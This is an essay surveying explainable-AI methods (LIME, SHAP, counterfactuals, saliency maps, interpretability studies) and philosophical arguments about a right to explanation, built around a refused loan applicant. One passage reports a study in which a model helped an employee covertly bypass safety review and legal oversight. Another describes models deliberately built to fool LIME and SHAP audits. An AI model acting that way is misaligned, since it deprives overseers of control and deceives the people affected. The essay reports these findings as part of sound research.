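Both methods always give the same answer, but they go through different intermediate steps. The network was so small that Méloux and colleagues could examine every part of it, but this did not reveal which steps it uses. They found 85 sub-networks that performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, all consistent with its neurons' activity. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They also started from two candidate methods and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both methods fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether, so this search did not show which one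 the network uses either.

Larger networks of this type had far more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer. Looking for the simplest explanation still left more than one. Nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a language model, so we don't know whether the problem is as bad there. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working sub-networks in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that size alone does not solve the problem.

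The result matters less for some questions than for others. All the rival explanations agree on what the network outputs for the inputs tested. For a bank's loan model, they would agree on whether a different postcode would have changed a particular refusal, if the tests covered that case, but disagree on how the postcode led to the refusal. An explanation that predicts and helps to control a model's behaviour may be enough for an engineer, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. It is not enough for someone who wants to know whether the chatbot favoured the younger patient out of concern for fairness or through some other calculation that gives the same results.

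### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) accept the practical standard and test explanations by whether they help someone predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did. When the researchers' automated investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors. In another example, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", which few people would offer as a moral reason for helping.

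They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. An AI agent read a transcript of the model's behaviour and had to predict whether a given edit would change that behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but their output hardly ever described one as causing the other. The tools can still be useful, since they had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model. This experiment also did not allow steering or other interventions, because those could have revealed the answer directly.

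Models can also learn to make these predictions about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of many such edits, and the models became better at predicting whether a new edit would change their behaviour. They also improved on hint tests, which had not been part of the training. Earlier training methods had mostly used planted hints, and their benefits generalised poorly. One raised performance by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions. Training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave mixed results, so a model that can correctly predict whether reversing the slant would change its recommendation may still explain its reasons for that recommendation poorly.

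A member of the hospital committee can repeat the question several times with the slant reversed, and several more with the patients' waiting times swapped, to see which change alters the recommendation instead of relying on the chatbot's prediction.

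## How single decisions are explained and where the methods fail

A loan model outputs only a number, with no reasons. To explain the number, the bank can change the inputs and see how the output changes, as the committee member could with the chatbot. The best-known explanation methods automate this. They work on almost any model, so the bank can use them without giving up an accurate one. But their explanations are post hoc and may not be faithful, and researchers have found several ways in which they mislead.

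### LIME: a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single case. For the refused applicant, it works roughly like this:

1. Invent a few thousand applicants by varying her details at random.
2. Run the bank's model on each of them.
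3. Give each one a weight, which is larger the more closely they resemble her.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model, z is an invented applicant, π(z) is that applicant's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses. In the resulting explanation, each missed payment might add four percentage points to the risk of default, and each extra £1,000 of income might subtract one.

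Those figures hold only near this applicant, and someone has to decide what counts as near. Suppose the model's estimate of risk falls steeply as income rises to £30,000 and hardly changes after that. For an applicant on £28,000, a narrow neighbourhood gives income a large coefficient. A wide one includes many invented applicants with higher incomes, so the coefficient shrinks. Nothing about the applicant determines which width is right. The random sampling adds uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring and reporting how well the simple model fits, which a bank could easily do.

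LIME is more clearly useful to engineers. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them labelled as atheist. An engineer can check this and fix the data, so a rough explanation is enough, but the refused applicant has no way to check one.

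### SHAP: dividing the credit among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the applicant's features. The winnings are the difference between her score and the average score of a *reference group*, the people she is compared with. SHAP reveals her features to the model one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Because the change depends on what the model already knows, SHAP averages over every possible order:

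φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S are the applicant's own and the rest come from members of the reference group. This substitution is needed because most models cannot run with missing values.

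Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley value formula is the only additive way of dividing credit among features that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its baseline output, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature must not lose credit if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

Suppose a loan model uses only income and missed payments, and estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.9. The bank could compare her with all its borrowers or only with those with the same income.

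| What the model knows about the applicant | Average risk, compared with all borrowers | Average risk, compared with borrowers on her income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Her income | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Her missed payments | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When SHAP compares her with all borrowers, her income adds 0.1 if it is revealed first (0.3 − 0.2) and 0.5 if it is revealed after her missed payments (0.9 − 0.4), so its share is the average, 0.30. Her missed payments add 0.2 if revealed first and 0.6 if revealed second, so their share is 0.40. The shares add up to 0.70, the gap between 0.2 and 0.9. When SHAP compares her only with borrowers on her income, revealing her income changes nothing in either order, so its share is 0, while her missed payments again get 0.40.

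The model and the applicant are the same in both columns. The bank could tell her in one letter that her income and missed payments both counted heavily against her, and in another that her income played no part, and both letters would report correct calculations. The first explains why she scored worse than borrowers in general, and the second why she scored worse than people with her income. Neither calculation establishes whether income ought to count. If a person who asks "why?" wants a justification, as Müller thinks, a share of 0.30 is at most the beginning of an answer.

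### Who is in the reference group

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found the same effect in a model trained on real loans. The model estimated a 0.28 risk of default for one high-income borrower, too high for a loan under the cut-off they assumed. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, income and credit score each got a share of 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, each got 0.02 and the debt-to-income ratio got 0.03. These shares are small, but the average risk among accepted applicants was only 0.05. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest share in both comparisons, so the choice of group affected whether the other reasons appeared but did not change the main one.

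Merrick and Taly recommend comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones, since she presumably wants to know what set her apart from them. *Do not explain without context* (2021) compares one credit applicant with all customers, with those who repaid and with those who defaulted, and also gets different explanations. But it recommends using the defaulters as the reference group, because its applicant had defaulted despite a middling score and the question was why the model had rated that person differently from other defaulters. The right group depends on the question, which the bank chooses when it sends an explanation.

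*RelShap* (2026) describes the effect of the choice of reference data as negligible, but it compares a model's training data with the full dataset, which normally describe the same population. It also notes that explanations can change substantially when the reference data are heavily skewed or manipulated. All applicants and accepted applicants are different populations, so the finding gives little reassurance about the refused loan.

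SHAP's explanations also depend on how it fills in the feature values withheld from the model. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose model recommends every man and no women. In its data, all the good lifters are men. One version of SHAP fills in the withheld values from people who share the known ones. For a man who lifts well, it gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, although lifting has no effect on the output. Another version fills them in from everyone, and gives sex 0.10 and lifting zero. An auditor who used the first version could conclude that lifting ability affected the model's recommendations.

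### Running SHAP twice

The number of sets in the formula doubles with every extra feature, so exact calculation is infeasible for a model with hundreds of inputs. Programs estimate the shares from samples, often with only 100 people as the reference group. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026) repeated the calculation for the same models and the same people with a new sample each time.

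For one type of neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs on a dataset of 45,000 credit records. The top feature was much steadier on two smaller datasets, one about credit and one about diabetes, where the usual one kept its place in about 96% to 97% of runs. Lower-ranked features could still change on these datasets. For one confident refusal in the smaller credit dataset, the top three reasons were the size of the loan, its length and the applicant's existing credit lines in one run, and savings, current account and credit history in another.

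The shares hardly changed, but a tiny change can reorder features whose shares are nearly equal. This matters little to an engineer who looks at the sizes of the shares, but a great deal to an applicant whose letter lists the "main reasons". A larger sample helps but takes more computing time. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the sample with a small number of typical cases. The runs then agreed much more, but on the large credit dataset the top three features usually differed markedly from those calculated with the full data. The researchers recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. A bank that did this might have to tell some applicants that it could not identify the main reason.

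### Counterfactual explanations

Attributions describe how an output compares with others, but a loan applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her directly. In their example, a bank refuses someone who earns £30,000 and says it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The statement describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant and does not require anyone to understand the model's weights.

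To find such a statement, they search for an altered applicant x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is the altered applicant, y′ is the output she needs, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The squared term pushes x′ towards approval, while the distance term keeps it close to x. The search raises λ until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then add up the results.

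The choice of d strongly affects the result. The earlier one-neuron loan model approves an applicant if 2 × income − 1.5 × debt + 0.2 is at least 0. The refused applicant has an income of 0.3 and a debt of 0.8.

| How the search measures change | Smallest change that gets the loan |
|---|---|
| Add the change in income to the change in debt | Raise income from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Take the straight-line distance on a graph of income and debt | Raise income to about 0.43 and cut debt to about 0.70 |
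| Add the changes, but count debt at half because it varies twice as much between people | Cut debt from 0.8 to about 0.53 |

All three statements are true of the same refusal, and so are infinitely many others, because any combination of income and debt past the cut-off would reverse it. A decision by a deep network with hundreds of inputs can be reversed in far more ways. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, question whether any one measure of the "smallest change" can be sensible in general. Wachter and colleagues made a similar point and suggested giving people several varied counterfactuals.

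The bank can choose whichever of the many true explanations suits it. Huang and Grote cite the term "explanation hacking" for this. The bank could tell the applicant to earn more and leave out that she would also have got the loan with a different postcode. The advice about income would help her if she reapplied, but the fact about the postcode would matter more if she wanted to challenge the refusal.

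Counterfactual advice can also fail because changing one feature can change others. Moving to a better-paid job would raise her income but reset her years in the job to zero, and the model might refuse her again. Huang and Grote describe work by Karimi and others that searches for the easiest action and accounts for its effects on other features. This is a clear improvement, but the bank then needs an accurate model of how people's finances change as well as a model of who repays.

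### Explanations that don't depend on the model

A faithful explanation should change if the model changes enough. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the pixels that mattered most in an image, such as those showing a shadow on the lung in a chest X-ray. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. If a map looks the same after either change, it can't be showing what the network learned about the image.

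Some methods failed, including guided backpropagation. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces edges in an image. Simple gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, passed, as did a method called Grad-CAM. Passing is a minimum requirement, because it shows only that a map depends on the model. The failures show how misleading a map's appearance can be. A doctor would find a neat outline of a lung convincing, but an edge detector can draw one without using any information about disease.

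*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, showed that a dishonest institution could design a discriminatory model whose explanations look innocent. Both methods test a model on invented people, many of whom are implausible, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in one job. The researchers built models that applied a discriminatory rule to inputs that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest. In one demonstration, the model predicted reoffending from race alone for real defendants, yet LIME often named an irrelevant feature as the most important. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool.

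This attack requires someone to build the model deceptively, so it doesn't show that LIME and SHAP fail this way by accident. The attack also depends on the explanation method using unrealistic inputs. An auditor who took real records and changed only the defendant's race should catch many such models, because most of the altered records would still look real. The danger is greatest when the institution produces the explanations itself and nobody else can run the model. The institution may not even need a deceptive model, because it could skew the explanation by choosing a convenient reference group.

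### Disagreement between methods

Honest users can also get conflicting explanations when they apply more than one method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision disagree on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards or against refusal.

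The interviewees minded when two explanations differed in their top features, or in the order or direction of those features. They did not mind that the numbers differed, since LIME reports the slopes of a fitted line and SHAP reports shares of a total. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured disagreement on these three points. For example, if two methods each list three top features and share two, their agreement on features is 2/3. Six popular methods often disagreed across four real datasets and several kinds of model.

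Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME describes how the model treats cases similar to the applicant's, while SHAP compares her with a group who may be very different, so both can be right. But the applicant usually can't tell from her letter which kind of explanation she has been given. The data scientists also had no good way to choose between methods. In a separate online study with 24 of them, 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do.

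*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This might make a model simpler and so easier to explain. It could also remove disagreement as a useful warning, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

A higher income can lower an applicant's risk even when her income got a share of 0, though she will probably read the 0 as meaning that it would not have helped. In the loan example, her income got 0 when she was compared with borrowers on the same income. The other column shows that if she kept her missed payments but had the incomes of borrowers in general, her average risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.4.

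Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average for the reference group. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

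Suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether the estimated risk rises or falls as income increases near the applicant's own income. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising a rise, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognising a fall. A person who ignores the attribution and says "rise" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a total above 1. For any attribution, there are two models that both produce it, one in which risk rises near the applicant and one in which it falls. The models differ in how they treat people far from her, which affects her shares but not what would happen if her income changed slightly.

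The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously, that some of the reference group lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the type of model be flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside the neighbourhood. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and attributions describe linear models correctly. The theorem is also about guarantees across all models of a type, so attributions may still usually work on the models that people train.

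Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested this on networks trained on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They changed one feature at a time to see how each model behaved, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to random guessing. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images. This fits the theorem, because the tests involved small changes near a case, which is what LIME and gradients measure. These results make SHAP a poor basis for advice to an applicant, although it may still correctly describe how she compares with a group.

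They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. With ten features and a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change in those features noticeably alters the output, with no false alarms. A bank could run that many queries overnight, but an applicant would need the bank's permission to run any.

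*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, as income and savings usually are. It suggests attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

### When an explanation is informative

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask what a person can learn from an explanation beyond the decision itself. When a model refuses her, the refusal alone is consistent with many possible models. The explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other people. If the remaining models could still treat any finite group of other people in every way that was possible before, she has learned nothing reliable about the model's behaviour.

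| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient can change only gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual found by an ordinary search | Any smooth function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual known to be the closest | (none of these) | Always, for these types of model |

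The last two rows matter most to an applicant. If £45,000 is the closest income that would have got her the loan, she knows that every smaller change would have failed. But practical search programs are not guaranteed to find the closest case. Without that guarantee, she knows only that the model would approve her at £45,000, and it might still refuse her at £46,000. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations leaves the same gap.

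This standard is strict because it counts only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. People normally rely on what is likely, and most lenders would be surprised by a model that approved an income of £45,000 and refused one of £46,000. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning with probabilities might give a different result. They consider the methods reasonable for exploring data or finding bugs, but for high-stakes decisions they propose also telling the recipient something about the model, such as how quickly its output can change. This seems a practical improvement. If the bank could promise that a higher income never counts against an applicant, telling her that £45,000 would have been enough would also tell her that any higher income would have been.

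### Models that people can read

If explanations are reliable only for fairly simple models, the bank could use a simple model and show it to people. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), because a model that people can read needs no separate explanation. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the black box itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases, and nobody can tell the applicant whether hers is one of them.

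Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues used an algorithm to find a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A 19-year-old man can see that the prediction rests on his age and sex, and can argue that it should not. However, COMPAS is right only about two-thirds of the time, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that simple rules can match the best models on other problems.

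A readable model also helps the people who use it. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained a *generalised additive model* to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Such a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a doctor can look at the curve for age or blood pressure. Theirs also included some pairs of features, and was about as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had given those patients more intensive care, but sending them home on that basis would have been dangerous. The doctors could see the mistake and remove it. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

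The main objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee began from a "tension between accuracy and interpretability", and Krishna and colleagues write that complex models often do better. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for data whose features already mean something, such as income or previous convictions. She argues that many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. She does not make this claim about raw images, where single pixels mean nothing.

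Recent evidence on tabular data mostly supports her. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. But black boxes have also improved. Noah Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported that TabPFN, a large network trained on millions of artificial datasets, beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 records. If that advantage holds against the best additive models, choosing a readable model for a small dataset now means giving up more accuracy. A large bank has far more records than that, so the result is weak evidence about models for its loan decisions.

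Losing even one percentage point of accuracy means 100 more wrong decisions over 10,000 applications, and the people affected would probably prefer a correct decision to one they can understand. But a bank can measure this loss before it chooses a model, by training an interpretable model and a black-box one and comparing them on held-out records. It is harder for the bank to measure how often its post-hoc explanations mislead people.

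A model may also be simple in form but too large to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can make sense of a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features matter, even if every weight is visible. And if, as Rudin argues, many models fit the data equally well, the applicant can see exactly why a readable model refused her loan, but another model, just as readable and accurate, might have approved it.

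## The view that people are owed the actual reasons

Suppose the bank's model is highly accurate and correctly predicted that the refused applicant would default, but nobody at the bank can say what in her file led to the low score. Several philosophers think she has something to complain about even though she would not have repaid the loan, because an institution can wrong people by how it decides as well as by what it decides. They give different grounds for this, and only some of those grounds require the bank to find out what actually produced the refusal.

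### Self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's Josef K., whom the authorities arrest and later execute without ever telling him the charge. Vredenburgh sees a broadly similar case in Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

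Josef K. and the teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. One part of this is having a say in the rules. The applicant can't object to the bank considering how long she has been in her job if she doesn't know that it does. Another part is planning, such as deciding whether to pay off a credit card or look for better-paid work before she reapplies. A third is being able to hold the bank to account, for example if it has recorded someone else's missed payments as hers.

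Vredenburgh argues that this interest is strong enough to ground a right when an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. Lenders qualify in a society where people need credit to carry out their plans. The right must also protect the interest better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

One alternative is to give people evidence that something may be wrong, without an explanation. Vredenburgh tests this with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have known what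 to do with it. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know why an institution treats a feature as relevant, not just that it does. If a bank tells an applicant only that her short time in her job counted against her, she can't judge whether time in a job is a good sign of anything.

Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opacity can undermine people's autonomy by hiding important ways they could affect the outcome, even when a system is reliable and other worries about it are resolved. Perhaps a rejected loan applicant could have become a safe borrower and got the loan by clearing one small debt six months earlier, but she had no way to see that option.

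This ground applies even though the refusal was correct. The applicant may want to borrow again next year, and she has an interest in the bank's rules however they affect her now. Her interest in correcting mistakes also applies, because she can't know that the bank made none until someone explains the decision.

### Consideration

Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. Some of these duties are epistemic and concern how decision-makers handle evidence, including accuracy, evidence they ignore, and evidence it is morally wrong to use. Others are practical and concern how they get from the evidence to a decision. Grant and colleagues argue that automated systems sometimes lead institutions to violate these duties, and that this weighs heavily against opaque systems.

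Suppose the applicant's file shows three missed payments, all from a period she spent in hospital, and six years of regular payments before that. A careful loan officer would ask whether the missed payments are good evidence that she would miss more. The model may have given weight to the six years of regular payments, ignored them, or relied mostly on her postcode. Any of these could have produced the same correct refusal, and the bank can't tell which one did. Testing the model on 10,000 other applicants shows how often it is right, but doesn't show how it used the information in her file.

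The practical duties are the easier ones to meet when a model is opaque. Someone at the bank chose to lend only above a certain chance of repayment, weighing the harm of refusing good borrowers against the cost of bad loans. The bank can state and defend that choice without knowing how the model calculates the chance.

One difficulty with this ground is that not knowing whether you have met a duty is different from breaking it. If the model happened to weigh the evidence well, the applicant may have lost nothing. The best reply is that someone has to actually consider the applicant's case, and good results do not show that anyone did. A judge who signs a reliable clerk's drafts without reading them has not considered the cases, even if every ruling is right.

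But the clerk has considered them, and courts can sensibly delegate much of their work to clerks. Whether the bank can delegate to a model in the same way depends on whether the model responds to evidence because of what makes it relevant. This is close to the question of whether the model is competent as well as accurate, which we cannot answer with an accuracy score.

Consideration is the ground for this view that comes closest to requiring the actual reasons. A loan officer who found a good justification after the refusal would show only that the bank could have refused the loan properly, not that anyone had considered the applicant beforehand. The officer's review would count as consideration if she carried it out before the decision and was free to reach a different result.

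### Legitimacy

Some writers look beyond the applicant to everyone who lives under the bank's power. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He thinks good results do not justify power by themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

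1. In general, people may exercise power over others only if they follow proper procedures and have the authority to do so.
2. They meet these conditions only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether they do.
3. When they use opaque systems, the community cannot find this out without explanations.
4. Therefore, people who exercise power through such systems must be able to explain how they decide.

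The second premise is the most disputable, because it seems possible to follow proper procedures in secret. Lazar replies by imagining a town that has a computer choose 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. The town did appoint her, but she can't prove it, and Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give her authority. He also argues that people who can't tell whether an institution treats them as equals do not have an equal relationship with it.

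Lazar would want an explanation of the refused loan to reveal what evidence the model used. He gives browsing history as an example of something that should not affect a person's credit. He would also want to know whether the bank treats similar applicants alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and whether an equally good model would have approved the loan. A refusal could be correct and still fail on any of these points.

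One bank may not have enough power for the argument to apply with full force. An applicant it rejects can try other lenders, though this helps less if they all buy the same credit score. Lazar is especially concerned about concentrated power, and observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS, the reoffending model, could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Vredenburgh likewise thinks that personalised explanations matter less where lenders have to use several scoring models. The legitimacy argument is therefore stronger against a shared score than against one bank's own model.

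Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" as sociologists do, to mean the belief among people subject to power that the power is rightful. He argues that even accurate decisions look arbitrary to people who can't tell why a system acted. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that algorithmic decisions are acceptable only if the people who receive them consider them justified.

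These are good reasons for a bank to give explanations that people can follow, but weaker reasons for it to give true ones. If the bank blamed the applicant's debts when the model had relied on her postcode, she might still go away satisfied. Lazar's version avoids this weakness because he requires a justified understanding of the decision, not just a feeling of understanding.

### Answering to the person affected

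Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can be responsible for what AI does. Philosophers since Aristotle have usually said that people must control what they do and know what they are doing to be responsible for it. A loan officer who relies on an opaque model does not meet the knowledge requirement, because she does not sufficiently understand the model.

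Coeckelbergh's main addition is to consider the people *to whom* someone is responsible, whom he calls the "patients" of responsibility. They may demand reasons for a decision, and whoever made it should be able to give them. This justifies explanations in a way that doesn't depend on working out who was at fault. For example, a bank could close any responsibility gap by agreeing in advance to compensate everyone it wrongly refused, but still be unable to tell any applicant why it made its decision.

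Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, adds that the people affected must be able to reject the answer. On his definition, an accountable institution has to justify its conduct to them and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. An automatic letter that nobody at the bank is prepared to defend would not meet this standard.

The officer can truthfully give her actual reason for refusing the loan, which is that the score was low. She can defend that reason by describing how accurate the model is, much as Schmitz and Bryson think an official may cite a system's output as she would cite a rule. But if the applicant replies that she missed payments only while she was in hospital, the officer cannot say whether the score already takes that into account. She can justify using the model but cannot explain how the model arrived at this applicant's score,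 which is usually what an applicant who asks "why me?" wants to know.

### Decisions that a competent machine should not make

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that a morally competent machine would be the wrong choice for some decisions even if it reported its reasons faithfully. She imagines that developers have built moral agents without consciousness, which she has argued are possible. She then considers a view she calls *Indifference*, that we never have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker.

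Semler rejects the view that we should be indifferent between a human decision-maker and an equally capable machine. The view has some appeal, since we have no reason to prefer one of two human doctors who are equally good in every medically relevant way, and preferring a human to an equally capable machine can look like prejudice. Semler doesn't claim that humans make better moral decisions, but she thinks some decisions call for more than moral agency. Human decision-makers have moral status, so others can wrong them, and they feel emotions. The machines she imagines would have no moral status and at most a functional equivalent of emotion. She argues that these differences matter where relationships are involved and for some forms of responsibility.

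The patient who does not get the kidney may reasonably want the decision to come from people who could one day need a kidney themselves and will have to live with what they decided. A machine could give her the same reasons, and they could be the ones it actually acted on, but it would not feel the weight of having chosen against her. Semler's argument also helps explain what is wrong when Adam, in Sparrow's example, lets an app decide whether his father lives. Adam would be deciding as the man's son, which the app cannot do even if it reasons perfectly well.

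The argument is much weaker for the loan. The applicant has probably never met the loan officer and does not expect her to feel remorse. The bank is a corporation, which feels nothing either, and people accept decisions from corporations every day. Semler thinks her argument has implications for corporations as well as for AI. She seems best read as identifying a limited class of decisions that people should make themselves. Her objection would remain even if every explanation were faithful, unlike the objections to opacity.

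### Published rules or individual reasons

A critic could accept most of these arguments and still deny that the bank owes the applicant an explanation of why it refused her. Vredenburgh's right covers the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and general facts about what leads people to repay loans. She explicitly excludes the causal history of a particular decision, and allows institutions to describe a complex model with simpler rules that are only approximately true. She would give people free help from experts in using this information, similar to the help caseworkers give people in welfare systems.

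Lazar says institutions owe explanations primarily to the political community, and that they can meet this duty by showing that a decision system as a whole is legitimate. Where explaining each decision is infeasible, Abiri would accept published principles, short letters of reasons for serious decisions, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation.

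Vredenburgh's best example for general rules is Robodebt, the Australian government's system for detecting overpaid welfare. It treated people's income as if they had earned it evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, so any benefits claimed while out of work could look like an overpayment. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes in their own cases without a detailed account of how the system produced each notice.

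Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, replies that information about a whole system helps people object to the system but makes it hard for them to challenge a mistake in a single decision. An applicant may accept every fact in her file and dispute only what the bank inferred from them, which she cannot do without knowing what it inferred. Robodebt is a favourable example for the critic because the error was in the rule, and the rule was simple enough that anyone could redo the sum. A deep network has no such rule, and a simplified rule standing in for it would be wrong about some applicants, as Rudin says of simplified explanations in general.

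General information can also miss discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that a model may perform similarly across ethnic groups and still discriminate against a particular person. If the applicant would have got the loan had she been white, all else equal, they think she has grounds to demand a review, even if race was not the main reason for the refusal. She could not learn from statistics about the system that her race had changed the outcome.

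A compromise would be to explain individual decisions only when there is some evidence of unfairness, which is how Vredenburgh describes American discrimination law. This would be much less demanding than explaining every decision. But people need some information about their own cases before they can raise a suspicion. Behm, for example, learned his test result only because a friend told him. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test how a limited number of changes to their own details would affect the model's output. This could give the applicant enough information to start a review, though not a full account of her refusal.

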